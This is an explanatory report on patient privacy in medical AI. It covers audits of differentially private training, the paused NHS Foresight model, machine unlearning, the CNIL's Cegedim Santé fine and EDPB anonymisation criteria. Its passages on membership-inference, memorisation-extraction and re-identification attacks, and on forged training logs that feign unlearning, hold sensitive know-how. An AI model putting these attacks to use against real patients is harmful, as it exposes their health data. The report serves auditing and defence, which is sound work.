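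Tramèr and colleagues audited published software for a variant of DP-SGD. Its developers claimed ε = 0.21 for a model that reads handwritten digits. The auditors chose one image of a digit, gave it the wrong label and added a checkerboard pattern in a corner to make it more conspicuous. They trained 100,000 models with this altered image and 100,000 without it, and guessed that a model had been trained on the image whenever its error on that image was below a fixed threshold.

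The attack correctly flagged 4,922 of the models trained with the digit and wrongly flagged 174 of the others. If the claimed budget had been correct, an attack with 174 false alarms could have made at most about 216 correct detections. Even after a generous allowance for chance, the true ε had to be above 2.79. The auditors found an error in the code that made the added noise too small by a factor of 4,096, the batch size. They estimated that 1,000 models, or about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to disprove the claim.

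Another common mistake is to clip the average gradient instead of each patient's own. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) tested software with this fault and a claimed ε of 1.27, and found its privacy protection completely broken. Suppose 99 patients have a gradient of −3, one unusual patient has a gradient of 1,000, and the clipping limit is 4. The average is 7.03, which the program clips to 4. Without the unusual patient, the average would be −3, so that patient reverses the direction of the update. If the program clips each gradient first, the average is −2.93 with that patient and −3 without.

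Few hospitals can train a large medical model thousands of times, so newer auditing methods plant many test records in a single training run. The auditor might prepare 1,000 fictitious X-rays, toss a coin to decide whether to include each one in the training set, and later try to guess from the model which were included. According to *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025), these audits can give looser results but are practical for larger models.

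Audits of differential privacy are becoming more precise. In *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026), Agrawal, Wei and colleagues audited a model trained on small everyday photographs with a proven limit of ε = 8. Their method showed that the true ε was at least 6.7, while two earlier methods could show only that it was at least 3.3 or 4.7. A loose audit misses moderate errors. If the proportions stayed the same, software that claimed ε = 4 but really had ε = 6 would pass the weakest of the three audits, which would find about 2.5, and fail the new one, which would find about 5. The auditor has to observe every noisy update during training, so a hospital must plan the audit before training begins.

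An auditor can also test the software itself. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) ran privacy programs on pairs of datasets that differed by one record, using the same random numbers both times, and compared what the programs did internally. They examined 12 open-source libraries and found 13 violations. One program for generating synthetic data used the privacy budget twice but counted it once. Another could reduce its noise to zero.

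They also found a fault in Opacus, a widely used library for private training, which treated the exact number of records as public. In a small dataset, this number can help reveal whether somebody was included. Ziller and colleagues used Opacus to calculate their budgets but trained with other software, so the fault does not by itself undermine their results.

Passing an audit shows only that the auditor's attack failed to refute the privacy claim on the records tested. Cebere and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method, which can miss errors that appear only with other data.

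### Patients from under-represented groups

DP-SGD can reduce a model's accuracy more for small groups of patients than for large ones. Suppose each patient's gradient is clipped to a maximum size of 4, and the noise added to the sum of the gradients is typically about 40. Ten thousand patients with a common condition can together move the sum by up to 40,000, so the noise barely matters. Ten patients with a rare condition can move it by at most 40, so the noise may hide their contribution. Clipping makes this worse because unfamiliar cases often produce large gradients, which clipping shrinks.

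Evidence from patients is limited and mixed. Only five of the 74 studies that Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed examined differences between patient groups. In recordings of disordered speech, differential privacy reduced accuracy more for some age groups than for others. In an evaluation on X-rays and CT scans, the loss of accuracy depended on the difficulty of the diagnosis rather than the size of the group, and was greatest for rare or complex conditions. Differences between groups in that evaluation remained stable at privacy budgets of about 5 to 10.

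Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues compared scores by sex and age under the strict privacy budget of ε ≤ 1. Patients aged 70 or over had the lowest scores in 20 of 25 combinations of dataset and starting model. The starting model again made a large difference. Compared with training without differential privacy, the score of the worst-served group fell by 5.9 points when training started from the best chest X-ray model and by 17.7 points when it started from the model trained on labelled photographs.

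Measuring only the gap between groups can miss such a loss. With the photograph model, the gap between the best-served and worst-served age groups shrank slightly under differential privacy, from 6.6 to 6.2 points, because accuracy fell sharply for everybody. A hospital should therefore report the score of its worst-served group as well as the gap. The study could not examine race or ethnicity because the curated data did not record them.

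### Defending a chosen ε under Article 25

Article 25 sets no maximum ε, so a hospital has to show that its budget is effective against the risks to its own patients. Mohammadi and colleagues found that many studies omit basic details such as δ or the accounting method, and without them nobody can check the claimed protection. A hospital could keep a record like this:

| What to document | Why it matters |
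|---|---|
| The attacks the budget should stop, and the harm they could do | A budget that prevents reconstruction may leave membership exposed |
| ε, δ and whether they apply to an image or a patient | Patients with several images have weaker protection |
| Whether the guarantee covers adding, removing or replacing a record | The same ε means different things under each definition |
| Clipping limit, noise, number of steps and accounting method | An outsider can recalculate the budget |
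| The origin of the starting model | Its training patients may have no protection |
| Accuracy without privacy and at several budgets, including for the worst-served group | A regulator can see what stronger protection would have cost, and whom |
| Software version and audit results | The code may not provide the calculated guarantee |

Hospitals should compare privacy budgets using good training methods. A hospital that trained only from random weights could truthfully report that ε = 1 ruined its model, but a regulator might ask why it hadn't tried a suitable pretrained model. Cost cannot excuse an ineffective measure, so good accuracy could not justify an ε of a billion if the main danger is that a patient's presence in the training data reveals an HIV diagnosis.

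The hospital must also report the privacy budget for the entire training run. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues often got their best model well before the end, with only part of the budget used. They still state the guarantee for the whole run because they picked the best model after seeing how the later ones performed.

Each retraining on the same patients weakens their privacy guarantee. If the hospital releases a new model every year with ε = 3 per patient, a patient whose scans are used in five versions has a combined ε of up to 15 by simple addition. The hospital should keep a running total for each patient and decide in advance when their scans must leave the training set.

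## Foresight: a model trained on the records of 57 million people

Foresight is an AI model that predicts the next events in a patient's medical history. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it on the de-identified records of about 57 million people in England, inside a secure computing environment run by NHS England. NHS England paused the project in June 2025, after doctors' organisations complained that nobody had told them it was using GP records collected for COVID-19 research.

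That complaint was about permission and consultation, not about whether the model can reveal a patient's record. The researchers had not tested for that risk when they announced the project.

### How the researchers trained it

Foresight works on medical histories much as a language model works on text. The software turns each history into a sequence of tokens, such as a year, a diagnosis, an operation or a medicine. The model learns to predict each token from those before it, and NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* compares it to autocomplete. To estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack, the researchers can have the model generate 1,000 possible futures for that patient. If 80 of them include a heart attack, the estimated risk is 8%.

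An earlier version used the records of 1.5 million patients at King's College Hospital. The national version has 243 million weights and a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens (Ellershaw, Tomlinson and Dobson, *Foresight*, 2025). Its design comes from Llama, Meta's family of language models, but the team started from random weights, so the model has learned only from patient records. Training took four days on eight graphics processors.

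Published descriptions of the data differ. NHS England reports 57 million people and more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023. The team's slides list about 8 billion events from eight datasets, while *Foresight-SDE*, a poster by Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues, reports 51 million patients and 13 billion events. HDR UK's register entry, *CCU078*, lists 29 datasets that the project accessed, including mental health and maternity records. Some of these figures may describe different versions of the model. An auditor checking data minimisation would first need to know which datasets each version used, and why.

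### What the doctors objected to

NHS England collects coded GP records every month under legal directions issued for the pandemic. In its transparency notice, NHS England (2026) limits their use to COVID-19 purposes, apart from a recent exception for patients who join certain studies. It also promises to consult the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) on every request for access.

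On 29 May 2025 the two bodies' joint IT committee asked NHS England to report itself to the ICO and pause the project. The college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, said GPs wanted to be sure nobody was using the data "beyond its scope" (RCGP (2025)). NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it.

NHS England said that a GP advisory group had reviewed the data sharing agreement behind the project, according to Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025). But the health minister Baroness Merron (2025) said in *NHS*, a written answer to Parliament, that the group gave its advice in June 2020 and July 2021. Foresight was not approved until December 2023, according to the register. The advisers had therefore considered a general agreement on heart disease and COVID-19, not a plan to train a generative model.

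Foresight went through an approval process. The research programme's own board included an NHS England representative, whose agreement every project needed. NHS England could therefore have stopped Foresight or consulted the doctors, but it did neither. As at the Royal Free, a broad agreement took the place of a review of the specific use.

It is harder to say whether Foresight had a COVID-19 purpose. The team planned to test how well it predicted about 1,500 diseases in the 30 days after an infection and during 2023, but the register entry also mentions virtual screening and simulated clinical trials. The agreement restricts the model's use to COVID-19 research, but the weights contain no such restriction, and the model can predict any code in its vocabulary.

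### Where the project stands

The project is still paused. After the complaint, NHS England ended the programme's separate approval process and sent the pending projects to an independent advisory group. The group did not support most of them at first, according to medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint to the ICO that cites the group's minutes.

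The ICO appears not to have published its findings, and it withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England when someone requested it (ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025)). The fullest account is medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, which is openly hostile to the project. It reports that the ICO treated NHS England as the controller, rather than Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), the institute that led the programme. It also says the ICO accepted NHS England's view that Foresight was a COVID-19 project, but found that the project had not followed NHS England's rules. Outsiders cannot check this account without seeing the ICO's decision.

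In August 2026 the researchers published a preprint. By the time of the pause, they had trained several versions of the model and measured its performance on COVID-19 outcomes, but they had not asked to export the results. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) says that nobody has submitted the project for new approval.

Gray (2026), in *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026*, explains that a rule change in February 2026 lets NHS England share the pandemic GP data with approved studies on other subjects, but only for participants who have given explicit consent, or who lack the capacity to consent and can lawfully be included. The change does little for Foresight, because its 57 million patients never joined a study.

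### What the secure environment protects

A secure data environment lets approved researchers analyse records without downloading them. NHS England's staff check any results before they are taken out of the environment. Foresight's weights also stay inside it. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supply the computing power but have no access to the data or the model.

These safeguards help because a stranger cannot attack a model that they cannot query. They do not make the records anonymous, although DESIblitz reported that an NHS England spokesperson said the data were anonymised and that the GDPR "would therefore not apply". (The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU.) Michael Chapman, the NHS official in charge of the data, said it was very hard to be certain that nobody could be identified in such rich data. medConfidential gives the example of a mother of three. The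 combination of her children's birth dates is probably unique to her, so someone who knows the dates could use them to find every other diagnosis in her record.

Checking results works well for a table, where staff can see that a group of three patients is too small to publish, but nobody can check a model's 243 million weights this way. British research projects such as SACRO-ML and GRAIMatter are developing software and guidance for releasing models from secure environments.

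medConfidential would keep the model inside permanently and let out only the medical knowledge gained from it. That would suit research, but the team also hopes to help clinicians, who would need predictions about their own patients. A hospital could send a patient's history to the model in the secure environment and receive a prediction. But then every user could prompt the model, and its answers might contain somebody else's data.

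### Telling memorisation from prediction

Foresight is too small to have memorised most of its training data. In 2025 John Morris and colleagues estimated that language models of this general type can store about 3.6 bits per weight. Foresight has 243 million weights, so it could store about 110 megabytes. Its eight billion training events, each one of 40,000 possible tokens, would take up about 15 gigabytes uncompressed. The model could therefore store less than 1% of them word for word, but that is still equivalent to the full histories of about 400,000 people. People with unusual histories are the most likely to have their data memorised.

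The basic test has four steps:

1. Choose some patients from the training data and similar patients whom the developers left out.
2. Give the model the first part of each patient's history.
3. Record how much probability it gives to what really happened next.
4. Compare the two groups.

A correct answer alone proves little. If the history contains type 2 diabetes, a good model should predict metformin, the usual first medicine, whether or not it has seen the patient before. The cleanest comparison is between models trained with a patient's record and models trained without it:

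memorisation = average probability with the record − average probability without it

Here are two invented patients:

| What really happened next | With the record | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metformin, after a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes | 60% | 59% | 1 point |
| HIV diagnosis, after a cataract operation at 78 | 40% | 0.02% | Almost 40 points |

The first is ordinary medical prediction. In the second, almost all the probability comes from the patient's own record, so the model has memorised that record.

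The testers can train ten models, each on a random half of the population, rather than a new pair for every patient. Each patient's records are then in the training data for about five of the ten, and the same models provide the comparison for everyone. At Foresight's speed, each model would take about two days to train.

*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, by Sana Tonekaboni and colleagues, turned this kind of test into a toolkit for models trained on coded health records. The testers use the model as an outsider would, without access to its weights. In one group of tests, they prompt it with increasing amounts of a patient's record and compare its continuation with the real one. They also check specifically for sensitive diagnoses, because revealing HIV or alcohol abuse does more harm than revealing an age. A second group of tests examines embeddings,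 the lists of numbers a model uses to summarise a patient, to check whether they reveal more than they should.

The researchers tried the toolkit on EHRMamba, a public model trained on records from a Boston hospital. The more the attacker already knew about a patient, the more the model leaked. The risk is greater if an age, a sex and one operation are enough to extract another diagnosis, because a neighbour could know those details. An attacker who needs a dozen dated laboratory results probably has the patient's file already.

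Evidence from models trained on clinical text is mixed. In 2021 Eric Lehman and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, on hospital notes to which they had added invented patient names. They could not recover meaningful links between the names and the patients' conditions with simple prompts, but warned that stronger attacks might succeed. In 2025 a team at Yale tested newer and larger models, some trained on more than 13,000 inpatient records, and found memorisation in every setting. Their paper, *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, reports higher rates than earlier studies had found for general text.

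Foresight is less exposed than these models because its coded data contain no names or free text. The researchers would like to add clinicians' notes, according to King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025). Adding them could increase Foresight's exposure because notes contain many details that occur only once.

The project's leader, Chris Tomlinson, was asked in 2025 whether the team had tested for memorisation, and said that it might do so in future. The preprint's list of work completed before the pause, as quoted by medConfidential, does not include such a test. The team cannot run one during the pause, because the model exists only in an environment that the researchers may not use. NHS England could run the tests itself, or let the team back in for that purpose alone.

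### Three ways to remove a patient

If a test shows that the model has memorised a patient's data, or a patient makes a valid request for erasure, the developers can retrain the whole model, retrain part of it, or try to adjust the existing weights.

The most reliable way to remove patients who have left is to retrain the model from scratch without their records. Foresight is small enough to retrain cheaply. Eight processors running for four days use 768 processor-hours, which would cost about $1,500 at an assumed $2 per processor-hour. NHS England could afford to retrain the model every few months. The team would then have to repeat its accuracy tests and delete the old versions.

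**Training in separable parts** reduces the work of removing a patient's data. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method called SISA. The developers divide the patients into groups, train a separate model on each group and combine the models' predictions. To remove a patient, they retrain only the model for that patient's group. They can also save copies during training and restart from the last copy made before the patient's record was added. SISA made removal 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a dataset of shopping records, but only 1.36 times as fast on a large image collection.

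With 20 groups, each part of Foresight would learn from 2.85 million people, and retraining one part would take about five hours. The saving shrinks quickly as requests arrive. Requests from ten patients chosen at random would affect about eight groups, and requests from a hundred would affect nearly all 20. Splitting the data would also make rare diseases harder to learn. If 200 people in England have a certain condition, each part would train on the records of about ten of them, although NHS England gives the study of rare diseases as a reason for using the whole population's data.

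**Approximate unlearning** changes a trained model's weights without retraining it from scratch. One common technique, gradient ascent, reverses normal training by adjusting the weights to increase the error on the patient's record.

The earlier model of hospital stays shows the difficulty. Its weight was 1.01 after training on two patients, but would have been 0.65 if it had been trained on the second patient alone. One step of gradient ascent on the first patient's record lowers the weight to 0.81, so some of that patient's influence remains. A second step lowers it to 0.54, which is below the target. The developers could stop at 0.65 if they knew that was the target, but they would have to retrain the model to find out.

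### Why approximate unlearning is hard to certify

Researchers define unlearning as successful if nobody can reliably distinguish the adjusted model from one that never saw the patient's record. They usually express this with the formula for differential privacy, applied to the unlearned model and a model retrained without the record. In 2020 Chuan Guo and colleagues proved such a guarantee for simple models whose error has a single lowest point, which makes it possible to calculate how far one record has moved the weights. No comparable proof exists for ordinary deep networks. Their error has many low points, and a single record early in training can affect which one the network reaches.

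Developers therefore rely on tests, but a model can pass them and still hold the data. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues examined language models after unlearning. With unlearning methods designed to preserve general usefulness, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they should have lost. When the researchers rounded the weights to 4 bits, a routine way to save memory, the figure rose to 83%. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding removed much of the change, just as 1.01 and 0.97 both round to 1.0.

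Average test results can also hide a failure to protect individual patients. Jamie Hayes and colleagues showed in 2024 that the membership inference tests commonly used for unlearning overstate how well it protects privacy, because they apply one attack to all the records, while attacks adapted to each record detect more leakage. A hospital should therefore test the model on the records of the patient who asked for erasure.

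| Method | What an auditor can check | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | The list of training records, the code and a repeat of the training | An old version or a copy of the record survives |
| Separable parts | The same for one part, and the record of who was in which group | The developers used all the data earlier, for example to choose settings |
| Approximate unlearning | Attacks on the patient's record, before and after rounding or further training | A better attack finds what these missed |

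Even when a developer claims to have fully retrained a model without a record, the final weights are not enough to prove it. Anvith Thudi and colleagues showed in 2022 that a developer can sometimes construct a plausible training log that leaves out a record and still arrives at practically the same weights. A dishonest developer could present such a log and leave the model unchanged. The auditor needs a log that the developer could not rewrite afterwards, such as one whose fingerprints an outsider recorded during the original training.

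### If a patient opts out after training

Patients in England can opt out in two ways. With a Type 1 objection, a patient tells their GP practice not to share their identifiable records for purposes other than care. NHS England has agreed to respect these objections for the pandemic GP data. The national data opt-out covers research and planning more widely, but the NHS said it did not apply to Foresight because the data were de-identified.

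If a patient registers a Type 1 objection today, the practice should leave that patient out of future collections. The existing model stays the same unless NHS England retrains it without the patient's earlier data, and no public document commits NHS England to doing so.

The patient could also request erasure. Opting out would not trigger erasure by itself, because NHS England did not rely on consent to collect the GP data, so there is no consent to withdraw. NHS England might also invoke the exception for research, but it could hardly argue that removing one person from a training set of 57 million would seriously impair the study. The burden of retraining is generally a better argument, but it is weak here because the model can be retrained in four days.

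A patient portal could at least tell patients the date of the next training run and show them whether their objection arrived in time.

### When a model counts as anonymous

If a model contains no personal data, erasure requests do not apply to it. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that large language models store no personal data, because they break text into fragments and keep only statistical relationships between them. The EDPB rejected this as a general rule in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish authority. The opinion does not bind the UK, but it contains the most detailed regulatory test available.

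A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract data about the people in the training set from the model itself, or obtain such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. Authorities consider the means reasonably likely to be used, as they do for datasets. They have to decide case by case, and a model open to the public needs stronger evidence that it is anonymous than one available to a few employees.

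The EDPB describes the evidence an authority may ask for:

- **Design:** how the developers chose, filtered and pseudonymised the training data, and whether they used techniques such as differential privacy.
- **Governance:** audits showing that they built the model as planned.
- **Attack tests:** results for membership inference, the reproduction of training data and the reconstruction of records, using current methods.
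- **Documents:** any impact assessment, the data protection officer's advice and the remaining risks.

If the documents do not show that the measures work, the authority can find that the controller has breached its duty of accountability. It does not have to extract a patient's record first. If developers trained a model unlawfully, it can impose a fine or order them to delete the data or even the model.

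The opinion gives no number for "very unlikely", so two authorities could judge the same test results differently. Under the opinion's standard, Foresight would have good evidence of restricted access but no public evidence on memorisation. A controller in that position should treat the model as personal data, and keeping it in the secure environment is consistent with that.

### The European Health Data Space

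The EU is building a similar system for research under Regulation 2025/327, which creates the European Health Data Space. The regulation entered into force in March 2025. Its rules on reusing health data for research apply to most types of data from 26 March 2029 and to others, including genetic data, from March 2031.

| | Foresight | European Health Data Space |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The programme's board, including NHS England's representative | A permit from a public health data access body |
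| AI training | Not among the listed purposes of the GP data | A listed purpose |
| Place of analysis | NHS England's secure data environment | A secure processing environment |
| What may leave | Results that staff have checked | Only non-personal data |
| Opt-out | GP objection respected; national opt-out not applied | A right to opt out without giving reasons, with limited exceptions that national law may create |

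The doctors' complaint would have been different under the European rules, because an independent body would have had to approve the training of the model specifically. Patients would also have had a clearer right to refuse. But a European opt-out applies only to permits approved after it, so researchers with an earlier permit may keep using the patient's data. A patient who objects after training is therefore hardly better off than in England.

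Researchers may download only non-personal data. If that rule covers trained models, they will have to show that a model is anonymous before they can take it to a hospital, which would make memorisation tests more important.

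## Cegedim Santé: how a claim of anonymous health data is tested

On 5 September 2024 the French data protection authority (CNIL) fined the software company Cegedim Santé €800,000, mainly for collecting patient data from doctors' computers without authorisation. The company had not asked for authorisation because it considered the data anonymous. The CNIL's *Délibération SAN-2024-013 du 5 septembre 2024* (2024) explains in unusual detail why the data were not anonymous.

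### From the consulting room to the database

Cegedim Santé sells software to about 25,000 medical practices and 500 health centres. Doctors who used one of its programs, Crossway, could join what the company called an observatory. The company extracted data from participating doctors' patient files and passed it to clients for health research and statistics. In return, the doctors got a discount on the licence and access to the resulting studies.

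The data included each patient's birth year, sex, occupational group and region, and the date of every consultation. They also included allergies, family history, weight, blood pressure, diagnoses, prescriptions, sick leave and test results, but no names. The software gave each patient a code unrelated to their identity, encrypted the code again, and then sent the file over a secure connection. The company kept the data for three months.

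Patients had a different code at each practice but kept the same code for every visit to the same doctor. By March 2021, the database held 13.4 million consultations under 4 million patient codes, according to law.co.il's *France’s High Court Clarifies the Boundary Between Pseudonymization and Anonymization* (2026).

A rough calculation shows why a lasting code matters. Suppose the 4 million patients fall evenly into 90 birth years, two sexes and France's 18 regions, which gives groups of about 1,235 people. Suppose also that each patient saw the doctor on three random days out of 90. Somebody who knows a patient's group and some of the visit dates can narrow the search quickly:

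| Visit dates known | Other patients who would match, on average |
|---|---|
| None | 1,234 |
| One | 41 |
| Two | 0.9 |
| Three | 0.01 |

Without the code, nobody could tell which visits belonged to the same person, so the second and third dates would add little.

Knowing the doctor makes a patient even easier to identify. Cegedim Santé's *Précisions concernant la décision de sanction de la CNIL* (2024) puts the number of participating doctors at 2,000, or about 2,000 patient codes each. Only about 11 of a doctor's patients would share a given birth year and sex, and a single visit date would usually be enough to pick one out. The company held a table of the doctors' names, which it said a separate team kept on an isolated computer.

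### Why the CNIL found the data only pseudonymised

The CNIL's rapporteur, the member who examines a case and proposes a sanction, tested a small extract the company had supplied. He was quickly able to follow the treatment of a 12-year-old with a long-term illness, using only Excel and the company's own list of medical codes.

He did not find out the child's name. The CNIL replied that he did not need to, because the EU's Court of Justice had held in *OC v Commission* (2024) that a person only has to be identifiable. The CNIL reasoned that if a small extract revealed this much, somebody could identify patients by reasonable means from the full data, especially by adding outside information such as phone locations.

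Cegedim Santé called this demonstration theoretical. The objection had some merit, because following an unnamed child through a spreadsheet is easier than identifying the child, and the CNIL did not measure how often identification would succeed. But the company had to show that the risk was negligible, and its evidence was weak. Its analysis dated from October 2023, more than two years after the inspection, and combined only birth year, sex and whether the patient had children. It left out weight, diagnoses, prescriptions and consultation history.

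The company also submitted an outside evaluation, which measured k-anonymity, the size of the smallest group of people whose records look the same. The result was 1, so at least one patient's record was unique. The evaluators still concluded that the data were anonymous, because they thought a leak to somebody who could identify the patients was unlikely. The CNIL answered that good security does not make data anonymous. The evaluation also covered only the less detailed data the company had collected since 2022.

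Cegedim Santé also argued that it was only a processor for the doctors and its clients, but its own impact assessment had named it as the controller.

### One click too few

Part of the fine was for a default setting. French doctors can look up what the national health insurer has reimbursed for a patient. When they did so in Crossway, the software automatically saved the last 12 months of reimbursements to the patient's file, and the company's extraction program collected them. The CNIL found this unlawful because the law lets doctors consult the history but does not let a private company collect it each time a doctor consults it.

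The company also received data from another of the insurer's services, which lists a patient's recognised long-term illnesses. The CNIL found no breach there, because doctors could view the list without saving it, and saving it took an extra step that was left to them. The CNIL applied the GDPR's lawfulness principle, not Article 25, but the difference between the two services illustrates data protection by default.

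### The appeal

Cegedim Santé and two other companies in its group, GERS and Santestat, appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. The court rejected all three appeals on 13 February 2026. The fines were €800,000 each for Cegedim Santé and GERS and €200,000 for Santestat, according to HSF Kramer's *French Supreme Court rules on pseudonymisation vs anonymisation*.

In its summary of the ruling, the Conseil d’État (2026) states that pseudonymised data count as anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant. Identifying someone must be unworkable in practice, for instance because it would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour.

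Inside Privacy's *France's highest administrative court upholds CNIL's standard on anonymization* reports that the judges considered the risk of identification particularly high for patients receiving rare treatments. The group's pharmacy data included the prescribing doctors, whom anyone could look up online. It did not matter whether the companies had ever tried to identify a patient. The court also saw no need to ask the EU's Court of Justice for guidance.

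Nobody has ruled publicly on whether the newer version of the data is anonymous. Since 2022, Cegedim Santé had stopped collecting patients' occupation, region and number of children, excluded the oldest patients, and recorded height and weight less precisely. The CNIL declined to decide whether these changes made the data anonymous and invited the company to ask for advice. By the end of July 2024, the data were going directly from the doctors to another company.

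### Anonymous for whom?

Between the fine and the appeal ruling, the EU's Court of Justice decided *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which handles failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes, kept the key and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) objected that the SRB had not told people that Deloitte would receive their data.

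The same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The comments could therefore be anonymous for Deloitte if it had no reasonable means of identifying the people who wrote them. But the SRB could identify those people when it collected the comments, so it still had to tell them who would receive the comments.

A hospital that sends coded records to a research institute is in the SRB's position and must still follow the GDPR, even if the records are anonymous for the institute. The EDPB also points out that, under the judgment, the records become personal data for the institute too if it is reasonably likely to pass them to somebody who may be able to identify the patients.

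The ruling did little to help Cegedim Santé, because the French authority and court had both found that the company could identify patients with what it already had and what it could easily obtain.

### The EDPB's criteria on five visits

The CNIL had used three criteria from a 2014 opinion by the EDPB's predecessor. The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation revise them:

- **No Record Isolation:** no combination of values in the data belongs to only one person.
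- **No Linkage:** nobody can connect a person's record to other data about them.
- **No Inference:** nobody can use the data to learn something about a particular person that could affect them and that general knowledge would not have revealed.

Data that meet all three criteria are safely anonymous. If they fail one, they may still be anonymous, but the controller has to investigate further, in particular whether somebody could single out an individual.

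This invented table lists five visits to doctors in Lyon in 2025 by four women born in 1971. The middle columns show the postcodes and dates before and after generalising.

| Code | Postcode | Date | Area | Period | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 69003 | 14 January | 69 | January–March | Asthma |
| B | 69006 | 3 February | 69 | January–March | Asthma |
| C | 69007 | 22 April | 69 | April–June | Depression |
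| A | 69003 | 6 May | 69 | April–June | Depression |
| D | 69008 | 17 June | 69 | April–June | Depression |

The original data fail every criterion. Each patient's record is unique, so an employer who knows that a woman saw the doctor on 14 January can link her to code A and then learn from the May visit that she has depression.

Generalising the dates and postcodes is not enough while the codes remain. The EDPB counts everything known to relate to one person as a single record, even if it spans several rows. Patient A is still the only one with both diagnoses, B is the only one with asthma alone, and only C and D look the same.

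If the controller also deletes the codes, every row matches at least one row from another patient, so the data meet the first criterion. The employer can no longer link the January visit to a single row. But all three visits between April and June were for depression, so a colleague who knows that one of the women saw a doctor in May can infer her diagnosis without knowing which row is hers.

Merging the two periods would leave two visits for asthma and three for depression. The colleague could no longer be certain of the diagnosis, though a 60% chance of depression is still informative. To count under the EDPB's test, an inference must be accurate and reliable enough for somebody to distinguish the person and treat them differently, but it need not be certain. In a real dataset, the controller would look for larger groups with a mixture of diagnoses.

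The changes also have a cost for researchers, who can no longer see that a woman with asthma later developed depression.

### Two ways to apply the criteria

The EDPB describes two approaches. In the simplified one, the controller asks whether identification is possible at all, ignoring differences in what people know and can do. This approach is more cautious, but it can lead the controller to treat anonymous data as personal.

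In the contextual approach, the controller works out who could realistically obtain the data and what each could discover. The EDPB suggests that a controller can start with the simplified approach and use the contextual one if the data fail the simplified test.

In the EDPB's example, a research institute keeps a table of patient data under strong security. The institute assumes that the table might still leak. It concludes that its own staff, accidental recipients, hackers and public authorities would not know whose data are in the table, and that the patients' friends and relatives are extremely unlikely to receive it. By the same reasoning, the five visits without codes might be anonymous inside such an institute but not on a public website.

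That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about friends and relatives, who could read the table if a hacker posted it online.

The draft gives security more weight than the CNIL did in 2024. Under the contextual approach, good access controls can mean that outsiders are not reasonably likely to obtain the data, although the EDPB warns that such controls are not enough alone. The EDPB also advises against relying on people's lack of motivation to identify patients, a factor Cegedim Santé had wanted the CNIL to consider. A contract that forbids identification can support technical measures but does not count as a legal prohibition.

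### Re-identification experiments

Researchers have repeatedly put names to unusual records, which the CNIL's rapporteur did not do. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney bought a database, without names, of 2011 hospital stays in Washington State. She compared it with 81 newspaper stories about people who had gone to hospital, for example after a motorcycle crash. For 35 of the stories (43%), exactly one record matched.

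Australia published medical billing records for a tenth of its population, with a lasting code for each patient, as in Crossway. Although the government had shifted the dates by up to two weeks, in 2017 Chris Culnane, Benjamin Rubinstein and Vanessa Teague found unique matches for seven well-known people, including three current or former members of parliament, using public facts such as the dates of operations and births. A unique match in a 10% sample does not prove that the record belongs to that person, who may not be in the sample.

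Medical images can identify people without any dates or postcodes. Kai Packhäuser and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to recognise whether two chest X-rays came from the same person, using 112,120 published images of 30,805 patients. It was right for 95.55% of pairs. When the researchers used it to find the image in the collection most similar to a given X-ray, the top result showed the same patient 99.6% of the time. On other hospitals' images, the best figure was 94.4%. The network could recognise patients even after ten or more years.

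Those percentages apply when the collection contains another image of the patient, which a real attacker may not know. At an error rate of 4.45%, an attacker who compared an X-ray with those of 30,000 strangers would also get about 1,300 false matches, and so would need a much stricter threshold. Still, an employer with a named X-ray from a job medical could search a public collection for the same chest and read the attached diagnoses, even if the table of patients had been generalised.

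Clinical notes are difficult to anonymise because the details they contain may be unique to one patient. A note about a retired lighthouse keeper with a rare skin disease could still identify the patient after the name is deleted. In 2025 John Morris and colleagues used a language model to match notes from Weill Cornell Medicine in New York to patients after software had removed the identifiers. The model still identified the patients for 9% of the notes when the most effective of three removal tools was used. An attacker would need a list of possible patients and some information about them, which a hospital employee or insurer is more likely to have than a stranger.

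Lavender Jiang and colleagues (2026) also re-identified patients from cleaned notes in *Paradox of De-identification*. They found that a model could predict a patient's neighbourhood from the diagnosis alone, because diseases are unevenly distributed across a city. The EDPB expects AI agents to make such attacks cheaper and to find outside information faster. A hospital that tested its notes a few years ago should therefore test them again with current models.

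### The two American routes

Safe Harbor, one of HIPAA's two routes to de-identified records, requires a hospital to remove 18 types of identifier, including names, telephone numbers, medical record numbers and every part of a date except the year. The hospital may keep the first three digits of a postcode if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. It must also have no actual knowledge that somebody could identify a patient from what remains.

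Under the other route, Expert Determination, a statistician or similar expert documents why the risk of identification is "very small". The expert considers who will receive the data and what other information they could reasonably obtain. The law sets no figure for "very small", and experts often limit how long their finding is valid.

| | Safe Harbor | Expert Determination | EDPB draft |
|---|---|---|---|
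| Main question | Has the hospital removed the listed items? | Is the risk very small for the expected recipient? | Is the risk insignificant for everyone relevant? |
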